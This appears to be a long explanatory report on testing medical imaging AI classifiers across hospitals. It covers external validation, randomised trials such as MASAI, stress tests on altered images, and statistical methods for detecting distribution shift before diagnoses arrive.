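Some of the largest gaps in Yang and colleagues' study were between age groups. On MIMIC-CXR, error rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100 differed by up to 30 percentage points. In a collection of retinal photographs, the share of cases missed differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80.

These gaps exist before the model is used at a new hospital, but because of them, its overall performance can change if the new hospital's patients have a different mix of ages. A different mix of mild and severe cases can also change it.

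The neck fracture model in Suleman and colleagues' table was tested externally on older trauma patients, an example of age shift between datasets. Suleman and colleagues suggest that changes in anatomy or scan quality may explain its loss of specificity. A model trained mostly on younger necks could plausibly misclassify joint wear, which is common in old age, as a fracture. But the hospital changed along with the patients' ages, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss was due to age.

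A commercial product for the same task had the opposite problem. In *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care*, Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues (2025) report that Aidoc's software for neck fractures, which US regulators had cleared, had a sensitivity of about 89.8% in one large study but only about 54.9% in a later evaluation in practice. At the lower sensitivity, it would miss nearly half of fractures. The two studies may have included different kinds of fracture, so the change of site may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat regulatory clearance as proof of strong robustness.

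### A randomised trial in breast screening

Retrospective tests compare a model's scores with diagnoses already on file, whereas a trial can show whether using the software helps patients. The best-known example is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two arms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

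In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 5.0 in the standard arm. Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings, and false positives did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the standard arm. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening.

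The MASAI trial is much stronger evidence of clinical value than a retrospective AUC, but it measured radiologists and software working together, whereas an external validation study tests the software alone. Radiologists in the trial could overrule a bad score. The trial also took place in one region of one country, and it did not compare the software's accuracy there with its accuracy on the developer's test data. It therefore shows that the software worked well in that programme, but not how much its performance would vary across a wider range of clinics.

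### What the successful transfers had in common

The models that lost little performance often worked with images of consistent quality and labels that meant the same thing everywhere. All five hospitals in the tissue benchmark used the same definition of a tumour patch. When Koyun trained classifiers on one task and tested them on another, such as detecting tumours in lymph nodes and then distinguishing types of bowel polyp, the AUC was close to 0.50. No hospital would make such an extreme change, but the result shows that the high scores depended on keeping the task the same.

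Suleman and colleagues credit training data from several hospitals with limiting the drop in performance, and cite the prostate and bone metastasis models as examples. Their table supports this only weakly, since the prostate model's AUC fell by 0.04, which is tied for the largest drop. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with the size of the drop across their 86 algorithms and found none. The studies they reviewed covered many diseases and often reported their methods poorly, so they could have missed a real pattern. Varied training data plausibly helps, but these reviews do not establish that it does.

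Many of the successful tests also took place at sites that were not very different from those in the software's training data. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) reports that the five hospitals in the tissue benchmark are all Dutch. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) notes that three of them used the same type of scanner, so 6 of Koyun's 20 transfers involved no change of scanner type. A foundation model may also have been trained on slides made with similar stains and scanners, even if the small classifier on top of it was not.

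The software in the two prospective studies had also undergone some local testing beforehand. Researchers had tested Google's retinal system on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme before the study at nine sites. The Swedish group had tried an earlier version of its software on mammograms from Malmö, one of the places where MASAI later recruited women. Local testing is good practice and may be part of the reason these projects succeeded. A clinic that installs the same software without it cannot assume equally good results.

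## Testing a model on other clinics' data and on altered images

Before a clinic adopts a classifier, researchers can test it on data from other periods or hospitals. They can also alter existing images and check whether the classifier's answers change. Data from another hospital makes for a more realistic test, but it may differ from the training data in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused an error. An altered image differs from the original in one known way, which makes a changed answer easier to explain.

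### Test designs from a random split to a silent run

| Design | What is new in the test | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random split by image | Images | Performance on new patients |
| Split by patient | Patients | Effects of time or a change of hospital |
| Later period | Patients, and anything the hospital has changed | Performance at other hospitals |
| Leave one site out | Hospital | Performance of the final model |
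| Independent external site | Hospital, and often the rules for collecting data | Performance at a third hospital |
| Silent run | Live patients at the clinic | Effects on doctors' decisions |

When images are split at random, a model can score well by recognising patients from its training set. Suppose a patient has four X-rays and each has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. If one of them is in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, cite a study that detected Parkinson's disease from voice recordings and kept each speaker's recordings on the same side of the split. Its accuracy was between 82.7% and 86.8%, lower than in many studies that split the recordings at random.

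Splitting by patient avoids this problem and gives a fair test of weak robustness. Testing on a later period also covers changes the hospital has made since the training period, such as a new scanner or coding system. For example, a developer might train on patients from 2018 to 2022 and test on those from 2023. This could reveal a problem like the sepsis program's false alerts during the pandemic, but only if the change that causes it happens before the test ends.

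In a leave-one-site-out test, a developer with data from five hospitals trains five models, each on four of the hospitals, and tests each on the hospital left out. The five results show how much performance varies between unseen hospitals, but they evaluate the training procedure rather than the final model, which the developer will usually train on all five. Hospitals in one study also tend to follow the same labelling rules, as those in Camelyon17-WILDS did, so the model may perform worse at a hospital outside the study.

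An independent external site can differ in those rules too. Aziz and colleagues describe a model that detects kidney disease from heart recordings. Its AUC was 0.885 on 16,955 patients in the internal test and 0.861 on 10,476 patients from a community hospital. A model for liver fibrosis had an AUC of 0.816 in the internal test and 0.746 and 0.793 in two outside groups of patients. The definition of fibrosis differed between the groups, so some of the drop may come from the labels.

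In a silent run, the model scores each new patient at the clinic, but the staff do not see the scores. Researchers later compare the scores with the diagnoses. Unlike a test on archived images, a silent run includes the blurred photographs and slow connections that caused trouble in the Thai eye clinics. It cannot show whether doctors would act sensibly on the scores; testing that requires a trial such as MASAI. A silent run can also overestimate sensitivity, because patients the doctors consider healthy may never have the test that would reveal a missed disease.

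### When an external test is not really external

Two hospitals in the same city may treat some of the same people, so an external test may include patients from the training set. Suppose a model detects disease in 80% of new patients who have it and in 98% of diseased patients from its training set. If a fifth of the diseased patients in the external test were also in the training set, the measured sensitivity is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 80%, or about 84%, while a clinic with no shared patients should expect 80%.

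Public datasets cause a similar problem because researchers copy images from one collection into another. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, included the whole NIH collection in one of their COVID-19 datasets. Anyone who trained a model on that dataset and then used the NIH collection as an external test would be testing the model on its training images.

Foundation models make such overlaps harder to find, because the large network may have learned from the test hospital's images even if the developer didn't train the small classifier on them. These networks usually learn from images without diagnoses, so the effect is probably smaller than with ordinary leakage. But the network may have adapted to the hospital's stains and scanners, and an external test should examine how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

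A test set can also lose its independence through repeated use. Suppose 50 groups test equally good models on the same public dataset, and each measured AUC has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the best result would be about 0.045 too high on average. The actual error would be smaller because the groups share the same test patients, but the best result would still be too high on average.

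Developers can look for overlaps by comparing patient identifiers and searching for near-identical images. A clinic can ask the vendor for a list of all training data, including the data used to train any underlying foundation model. A silent run avoids most of these problems, because its images did not exist when the developer trained the model.

### From ten clinics to the next one

Suppose researchers test a classifier at ten clinics, each with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. The average AUC is 0.88, and the standard deviation between clinics is 0.05. If they treat the 10,000 patients as a single sample, they get a 95% confidence interval of about 0.87 to 0.89. That interval applies to new patients from the same ten clinics. For a claim about clinics in general, each clinic is one observation, so the sample size is 10.

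If each clinic's AUC is taken as exact, the 95% interval for the average over all such clinics is

0.88 ± 2.26 × 0.05 / √10, or about 0.84 to 0.92

The multiplier is 2.26 instead of the familiar 1.96 because the researchers have estimated the standard deviation from only ten clinics. A hospital that is considering the classifier needs a different interval, called a prediction interval, for the AUC at one new clinic:

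0.88 ± 2.26 × 0.05 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 0.76 to 1.00

The model has about an 8% chance of an AUC below 0.80 at the new clinic, even though the interval for the average AUC lies well above 0.80. With 100 clinics and the same standard deviation, the interval for the average would shrink to 0.87–0.89, but the interval for a new clinic would still be 0.78–0.98 because the clinics themselves differ.

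This calculation is simplified. Each clinic's AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance explains part of the observed variation, and the true standard deviation between clinics is closer to 0.045. The formula also assumes a symmetrical spread, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Repeating the calculation with log-odds gives a new clinic an AUC range of roughly 0.70 to 0.96, with a more worrying lower end.

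The most important assumption is that the new clinic resembles a random draw from the same population as the ten clinics. If all ten are university hospitals, the interval applies only to other university hospitals, and no formula can extend it to a rural clinic with old equipment.

### A stable AUC with a falling sensitivity

The developer's threshold can fail at a new hospital even when the AUC is high, as Zheng and colleagues' results on tissue slides showed. Suppose a classifier's log-odds scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for healthy patients and 2 for diseased ones. The developer sets the threshold at 0.72 to catch 90% of diseased patients. A new scanner then produces slightly paler images, which lower every patient's score by the same amount.

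| Change in every score | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 90% | 76% |
| −1 | 0.92 | 61% | 96% |
| −2 | 0.92 | 24% | 99.7% |

The patients' ranking never changes, so the AUC doesn't either, but at the largest shift the classifier misses three-quarters of the patients with the disease. Reporting only the AUC would hide this, and so would choosing a new threshold using the test hospital's diagnoses, as Zech and colleagues did to hold sensitivity at 95%. An external validation should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at a threshold the developer fixed beforehand.

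### Separating robustness from general quality

A model can do well at a new hospital because the change in data affects it little or because it is a better model overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate these explanations. They tested 204 models on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, and on other sets of photographs that researchers gathered differently.

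In their example, model A has an accuracy of 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B has 90% and 76%. A drops by 5 points and B by 14, so A seems more robust, yet B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images. To judge them, one needs to know how ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually do under the shift. Taori and colleagues estimated this from 78 models trained without any special measures for robustness. They converted the accuracies to log-odds and fitted a straight line, which gives an expected shifted accuracy β for each standard accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and expected results:

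ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If ordinary models with a standard accuracy of 80% typically reach 70% under the shift, and those with 90% reach 80%, then A has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −4. A is therefore the more useful model to study for a researcher who wants to know which training method protects against shifts, but a hospital whose images resemble the shifted set would still do slightly better with B.

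A model can have high effective robustness and still perform poorly. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data when developers add a protective measure. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test of video frames. But among models with one common design, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The training had reduced the drop in accuracy between the standard and shifted tests mainly by lowering accuracy on the standard test.

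The method is hard to use in medicine because fitting the line requires results from many ordinary models on the same two datasets. Yang and colleagues could fit one for their collections using their thousands of chest X-ray models, but a hospital testing a single product has nothing to compare it with. The method also works only if the models' results fall close to a line. They did so almost perfectly for one set of photographs and less closely for another, and the MIT researchers' examples of reversed rankings suggest that the pattern may fail completely.

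### Splitting a drop into its causes

A hospital that measures a drop in performance still has to find the cause, because the remedy depends on the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) also argues this. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop into parts caused by a change in the inputs, P(X), and a part caused by a change in the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y | X).

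The difficulty is that the relation can be compared only for inputs that occur in both places. They therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p is the frequency of input x in the training data, and q is its frequency at the new clinic. Suppose the new clinic's X-rays fall into three types, one of which never occurred in training.

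| Type of X-ray | Share in training | Share at clinic | Error rate in training data | Error rate at clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Faint shadow | 20% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Metal implant | 0% | 20% | – | 36% |

The overall error rate is 8% in the training data and 22% at the clinic. The shared distribution is two-thirds clear X-rays and one-third faint shadows. On that mix, the error rate would be 10% with the training hospital's relation between image and label, and 14% with the clinic's. The increase of 14 points therefore has three parts:

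- Difficult but familiar X-rays are more common in the shared mix than in training, which adds 2 points (from 8% to 10%).
- X-rays that look alike have different labels at the clinic, which adds 4 points (from 10% to 14%).
- The clinic has X-rays that were rare or absent in training, here mostly those with implants, which adds 8 points (from 14% to 22%).

Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each problem. A developer can give more weight to the difficult cases already in the training data, collect new labels or extra variables if the relation between inputs and labels has changed, and gather examples of any unfamiliar type. In practice there is no table of types, so the researchers train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones, and give most weight to the inputs it cannot confidently assign to either group.

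They checked the method on census data, in a case where they knew why accuracy dropped. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the model, and people in Maryland tend to have more education. The method correctly attributed much of the drop to a changed relation between the model's inputs and employment. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

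This method is harder to apply to medical images, because two hospitals may have almost no images in common at the level of pixels. Zech and colleagues' network, for example, could nearly always tell which hospital an image came from. One can instead compare features extracted by a network, as Cai and colleagues did with satellite pictures, but how the drop is divided then depends on the features. When they used a training method that makes features from two sources look alike, the part of the drop due to inputs shrank and the part due to the relation between inputs and labels grew. Dividing the drop also requires labelled cases from the new clinic.

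Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, applied a related method to a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. The data came from 53 patients, four centres and seven annotators. They estimated how well the model would perform if only the image acquisition changed, or only the annotation. Since the effect of each can depend on which changes first, they averaged over the possible orders, using Shapley values from game theory.

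| Test | Drop due to annotation | Drop due to acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| New centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

The larger figure is in the expected place in both rows, which suggests that the method works. But the variation is greater than the average in every cell, so relying on the result for a single clinic would be risky. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend further checks on simulated data with known causes.

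### How stress tests work

In a stress test, researchers create the shift themselves, so they know its cause. They take images with known diagnoses, alter them in ways that should not affect the diagnosis, and compare the model's predictions before and after.

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) changed the brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma (a setting that mainly affects mid-tones) of chest X-rays and skin images, each at six levels of severity, for a total of 30 altered versions. They trained chest X-ray models on CheXpert and tested them on held-out CheXpert images and on MIMIC-CXR. The models included convolutional networks like CheXNet and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

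The AUC was mostly stable, but at a fixed threshold sensitivity and the false-alarm rate often rose or fell together, as in the example of the pale images. The transformers' rates were more stable than the convolutional networks', although one transformer lost much of this advantage without pretraining on ordinary photographs. Islam and colleagues also found that the alterations affected some diagnoses and patient groups more than others.

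In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence models* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues tested models that distinguish melanoma from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists do. The researchers rotated and flipped the images and changed their brightness and contrast. These alterations led to false positives or false negatives for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the dataset. The result surprised the researchers because the models had been trained on images with the same kinds of alteration.

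Most changes in the estimated probability of melanoma were small, with a median of 0.014. A change that small affects the diagnosis only if the probability is already close to the threshold. The percentages also include any lesion for which at least one alteration leads to a false result, so they grow with the number of alterations tried. If 20 alterations each changed the answer for a different 1% of lesions, 20% of lesions would have inconsistent answers.

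Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, use a measure that avoids this dependence. For an image x with the correct label y, probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model is right after a random alteration δ of limited size:

R(x, γ) = P(f(x + δ) = y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

An image that the model misclassifies only under rare alterations can still have a probabilistic robustness close to 1, whereas a worst-case measure would count it as a failure. On slides of bowel tissue, the common network ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 90.68% for clean images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% for changes in colour saturation, 66.03% for poor focus and only 40.20% for motion blur. A larger network was more accurate on clean images but scored almost the same for motion blur, at 40.74%.

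These scores come from tests in which every image has the defect. If 5% of a laboratory's images had motion blur of that strength and the rest were clean, accuracy would be 0.95 × 90.68% + 0.05 × 40.20%, or about 88%. A clinic therefore needs to know how often each defect occurs in its own images to interpret a stress test.

The alterations should also suit the type of image. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) is a benchmark built from 12 datasets covering nine types of medical imaging. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, X-rays get electronic noise, and skin images get the dark corners that a dermatoscope can leave. The alterations have five levels of severity, so an increase in brightness might multiply the intensity by 1.1 at the lowest level and 1.9 at the highest. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets.

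| Network | Clean images | Altered images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 |

DenseNet121 is slightly better than the transformer on clean images but more than 12 points worse on altered ones. A developer who tested only on clean images would have chosen DenseNet121, the wrong network for a clinic with poor image quality. The ranking also depends on the measure. Di Salvo and colleagues compare each network's drop with AlexNet's, an older network, separately for each alteration. By that measure, ResNet50 is the least robust, although DenseNet121 has a larger average drop in the table.

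Earlier work found similar contrasts under deliberate attacks. In *Generalizability vs. Robustness* (2018), Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues compared two skin-lesion networks that were 81% and 80% accurate on clean images. Under attack, their average accuracies fell to 63% and 56%. A third network was only 71% accurate on clean images but did best under attack, at 64%.

### Whether altered images predict results at real clinics

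A model that does well on external data can still fail when the images are altered. According to Health Imaging's *Even AI struggles to work under stress, study suggests*, a prize-winning model that estimates children's bone age from hand X-rays did well on an external dataset. When researchers rotated, flipped, inverted or otherwise altered the external images, 57% of its readings had clinically significant errors. How much this matters depends on the alteration, since staff might notice an inverted X-ray but not a small change in contrast.

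It matters more to a hospital whether a model that passes a stress test will also do well at a new site. Taori and colleagues found little evidence of this in ordinary photographs. Effective robustness to artificial noise, blur and similar changes correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on a newly collected set of photographs. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual alterations, such as brightness and blur, predicted robustness on the new photographs better than the average over all alterations did.

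Other work gives more support for testing on artificially altered images. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) recommends it because no test set can contain every real variation. The paper cites a 2021 study by Faryna and colleagues as evidence that models robust to artificial variation are also robust to natural variation. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models that label every pixel of street scenes. The models' average performance on artificially altered images correlated with their performance in real bad weather and darkness (0.759).

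The figures of 0.24 and 0.759 conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw performance, and a generally better model will tend to do better on both kinds of image. Taori and colleagues first removed the part of performance that standard accuracy predicts. A stress test may therefore help to identify good models without showing which of two equally accurate models will transfer better. The artificial change also has to match the real one closely. In the street scenes, the correlation between performance on artificial and real images was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for artificial brightness changes compared with real night.

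Results on tissue slides also suggest that simple alterations don't reproduce all the differences between laboratories. *From Modern CNNs to Vision Transformers* (2022) used a neural network to recolour slides realistically, as if another laboratory had stained them. The models performed significantly worse on the recoloured slides, even though they had trained on images with simple changes of hue. They also performed worse on slides from a different source. Testing recoloured slides separately helps distinguish the effect of staining from the other effects of a new source.

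Researchers can also change the equipment instead of simulating the change. For *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022), a Finnish group cut thin sections from prostate samples of three patients. Four laboratories stained the sections on three types of glass slide, and the group scanned each slide on two scanners, which produced 72 images. This design is close to the intervention in Freiesleben and Grote's definition because the equipment changes while the patients stay the same. It provides good evidence about acquisition shift, but three patients cannot represent the variety of prostate cancer.

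*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), which tests foundation models for pathology, argues that altered images do not reflect the more complex differences in scanners, staining and patients. It adds a test that splits a dataset so that the features extracted from the training and test images are dissimilar. This test is harder than a random split and needs no data from a second hospital. However, it can use only the variety already in the dataset, so it cannot test a model on a stain or disease subtype that the dataset lacks.

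The skin-lesion study allows a rough comparison of artificial and real variation. Young and colleagues used photographs that patients' clinics had sent to dermatologists. Artificial alterations led to inconsistent answers for 16 of 101 lesions (16%). Of these lesions, 79 had more than one photograph, and 24 of those (30%) received inconsistent answers across their real photographs. Real photographs can differ in angle and magnification as well as lighting, so the artificial test probably understated the problem.

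The models were also less well calibrated on every test set than on the images used to calibrate them. On that same collection, one model was right 77.2% of the time when its confidence implied 90.7%. Testing on altered versions of the calibration images might not have revealed this, because the new patients could differ in other ways.

Artificial alterations mostly imitate acquisition shift. They do not change how common the disease is, how ill the patients are, or how doctors define a positive case. For example, the chest X-ray models' AUC for "no finding" fell by about 0.05 between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, while their AUC for fluid around the lungs rose by about 0.02. The AUC was mostly stable in stress tests on CheXpert images, so those tests would not have predicted either change.

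A failed stress test is therefore more informative than a passed one. A clinic whose images are slightly blurred has good reason not to use a model that fails on such images. If the model passes, the clinic has ruled out one cause of failure but still needs to test the model on its own patients.

### How often developers test robustness

Many developers publish no robustness tests. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, including language and image models, in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*.

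| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Test on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Test on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Test on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that only five were tested at an external site. Consistent performance on several datasets was the most common evidence, but Xian and colleagues consider it weak because the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. Two public datasets might come from similar hospitals or even share patients. The survey counts only the tests that developers reported, and some may have run others. It also covers foundation models in general, and products sold to hospitals may have been tested more.

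Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a specification for each task, listing the situations in which the model has to work, and test the model in each one. Their example for a program that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image defects, and variations in contrast and resolution. The program may refuse a scan if the quality is too low. The list defines the domain for a claim of strong robustness, and a clinic can check whether its own scanner is on it. The developer would still have to set a tolerance for each item, and any shortcut missing from the list would remain untested.

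## Measuring shift when diagnoses are not yet known

A clinic that installs a classifier has images from the first day, but confirmed diagnoses may take months. Until they arrive, the clinic cannot calculate the classifier's sensitivity or AUC. It can measure how much its images differ from the developer's, flag individual images that look unfamiliar, and estimate accuracy from the classifier's own scores. These methods are useful, but they cannot prove that the classifier works at the new clinic.

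### A harmless shift and a hidden one

Suppose a classifier screens retinal photographs for diabetic damage. At clinic A, new camera software adds a black border to every photograph, which the classifier crops off before scoring. A program that compares the raw files can distinguish every new photograph from the old ones, so the measured shift is as large as it can be. But the border doesn't change the classifier's scores, so it harms no patient.

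Clinic B has the same cameras and the same kinds of patients as the training hospital, but its doctors now count mild damage as disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have moderate or severe damage and another 100 have mild damage. The classifier flags 90 of the patients with moderate or severe damage and 20 of those with mild damage. Its sensitivity is 90% under the old criterion but 55% (110 of 200) under the new one. No comparison of images or scores could reveal this drop, because the photographs have not changed.

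Clinic A has a change in P(X) and clinic B a change in P(Y | X). Without diagnoses, a clinic can detect a change in P(Y | X) only if P(X) also changes. P(Y | X) can change even when the definition of the diagnosis stays the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model trained before COVID-19 vaccines to predict which patients would die. After vaccination, it would overestimate the risk, even for a patient whose X-ray looked just like one from 2020.

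### Comparing two sets of images

A clinic can compare its images with the developer's by training a second classifier, called a domain classifier, to tell them apart. This requires no diagnoses, because the label is where each image came from. The clinic trains it on part of each set and tests it on the rest. The domain classifier's AUC on the held-out images measures how easy the two sets are to separate.

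Even two batches from the same hospital differ slightly by chance, so the clinic needs a permutation test to decide when to raise an alarm. The clinic mixes the held-out images, divides them at random into an "old" and a "new" pile, recalculates the difference between the piles, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, about 5% of tests will still raise one.

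A domain classifier is better at detecting change within one hospital than at measuring how much two hospitals differ. For many pairs of hospitals, like those that Zech and colleagues studied, its AUC would be close to 1 whether or not a diagnostic classifier transfers well between them.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare two sets without a new classifier for each comparison. A network first turns every image into a list of numbers, its features. A function called a kernel then gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1:

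k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ)

Here a and b are the features of two images, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common choice for σ is the median distance between images. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two old images, plus the average similarity between two new images, minus twice the average similarity between an old image and a new one:

MMD² = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)]

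In this formula, u and u′ are features of different old images, v and v′ are features of different new images, and E means the average over all such pairs. If pairs within each set have an average similarity of 0.60 and mixed pairs have 0.50, the squared MMD is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.20. If mixed pairs also have 0.60, it is 0. A permutation test can again check whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

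A simpler option is to compare the scores that the diagnostic classifier gives to old and new images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores. For example, if 70% of old scores but only 55% of new ones are below 0.3, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The test doesn't detect changes in the images that don't affect the scores, so it would rightly not flag the border at clinic A.

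### Comparing patients with a membership model

*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2014) proposed a similar comparison for clinical data such as age, symptoms and blood tests. Researchers fit a logistic regression, the membership model, that predicts whether a patient belongs to the development sample or the validation sample. An AUC near 0.5 means that the two groups are alike, so testing the diagnostic model on the second group mostly measures reproducibility. The higher the AUC, the more the test measures transportability. In the paper's example, one of three external samples tested only reproducibility and the other two tested transportability. The diagnostic model performed adequately in all three, so a difference between patients did not by itself mean that the model would fail.

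*Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* used a membership model that included patients' outcomes as well as the predictors. A clinic still waiting for diagnoses has to leave the outcomes out, so its membership model cannot detect that a disease has become more common among patients with the same predictor values.

The framework also compares the average and spread of the predicted risks in the two samples, which a clinic can calculate without waiting for diagnoses. A higher average suggests sicker patients. A narrower spread suggests that the patients are more alike, which usually makes them harder to rank and lowers the AUC.

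### Shifts in retinal photographs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested several of these methods on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They first trained a classifier for diabetic eye disease and found that its sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The 0.50 figure comes from only 261 test images, but a gap that large would matter if a clinic mostly treated one group.

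They then simulated new clinics by keeping only some patients or photographs, such as women or images of merely adequate quality. The table shows their detection rates alongside the diagnostic classifier's performance on the same kind of patient or image. The detection rates are for a domain classifier trained on 1,000 images and tested on samples of 500.

| Images at the simulated clinic | Shift detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
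|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as before | About 5% (false alarms) | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Only patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 100% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Only images of adequate quality | 100% | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Only women | 4% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The domain classifier always detected the shift in image quality, although sensitivity stayed the same and specificity barely changed. It also always detected the shift towards patients with other conditions, where sensitivity rose but the false-alarm rate doubled from 2% to 4%. A clinic could not tell from the detection alone which of these situations it was in. The domain classifier flagged the shift towards women no more often than it flagged unshifted data, and this shift did not harm sensitivity or specificity. With 30,000 training images, however, the domain classifier detected it 79% of the time.

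Koch and colleagues expected MMD with a specially trained kernel to do best, because it had done so on simpler images. But it detected the change in image quality only 42% of the time with the same numbers of images. They suspect this is because researchers have more experience training ordinary classifiers.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used COVID-19 as a natural experiment in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system near Toronto. They repeatedly compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, with a 30-day gap between the periods. They represented each image by combining features from a network with a classifier's scores for 14 findings, then used MMD to compare the two sets.

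The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed fairly stable. The shift may have been harmless, but an average over 14 findings can hide a decline in one of them. When the researchers changed the share of patients from each hospital site, aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, but F1 scores for individual findings were more sensitive. The AUC also depends on labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that drift can make such labels less accurate.

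Detecting subtler changes took many more images. With 4,000 images in each set, the test could detect a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it fell far short. A large radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one might need months, by which time some diagnoses would have arrived. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those aged 65 or over had to reach 30% before the test detected it. This difference, which Kore and colleagues could not explain, would leave some groups less well protected than others.

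### Patient records in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. They applied MMD to the model's outputs, using data from 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. The model uses patient records, including laboratory results, rather than images, so the findings may not carry over to imaging.

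They detected shifts for younger patients, for patients admitted from nursing homes, and after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. They found none between men and women, or when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third blood test. They also detected a shift when they applied a model trained at community hospitals to academic hospitals, but not in the other direction. The MMD formula gives the same result whichever set comes first, so this asymmetry must come from the scores, which a different model produced in each direction.

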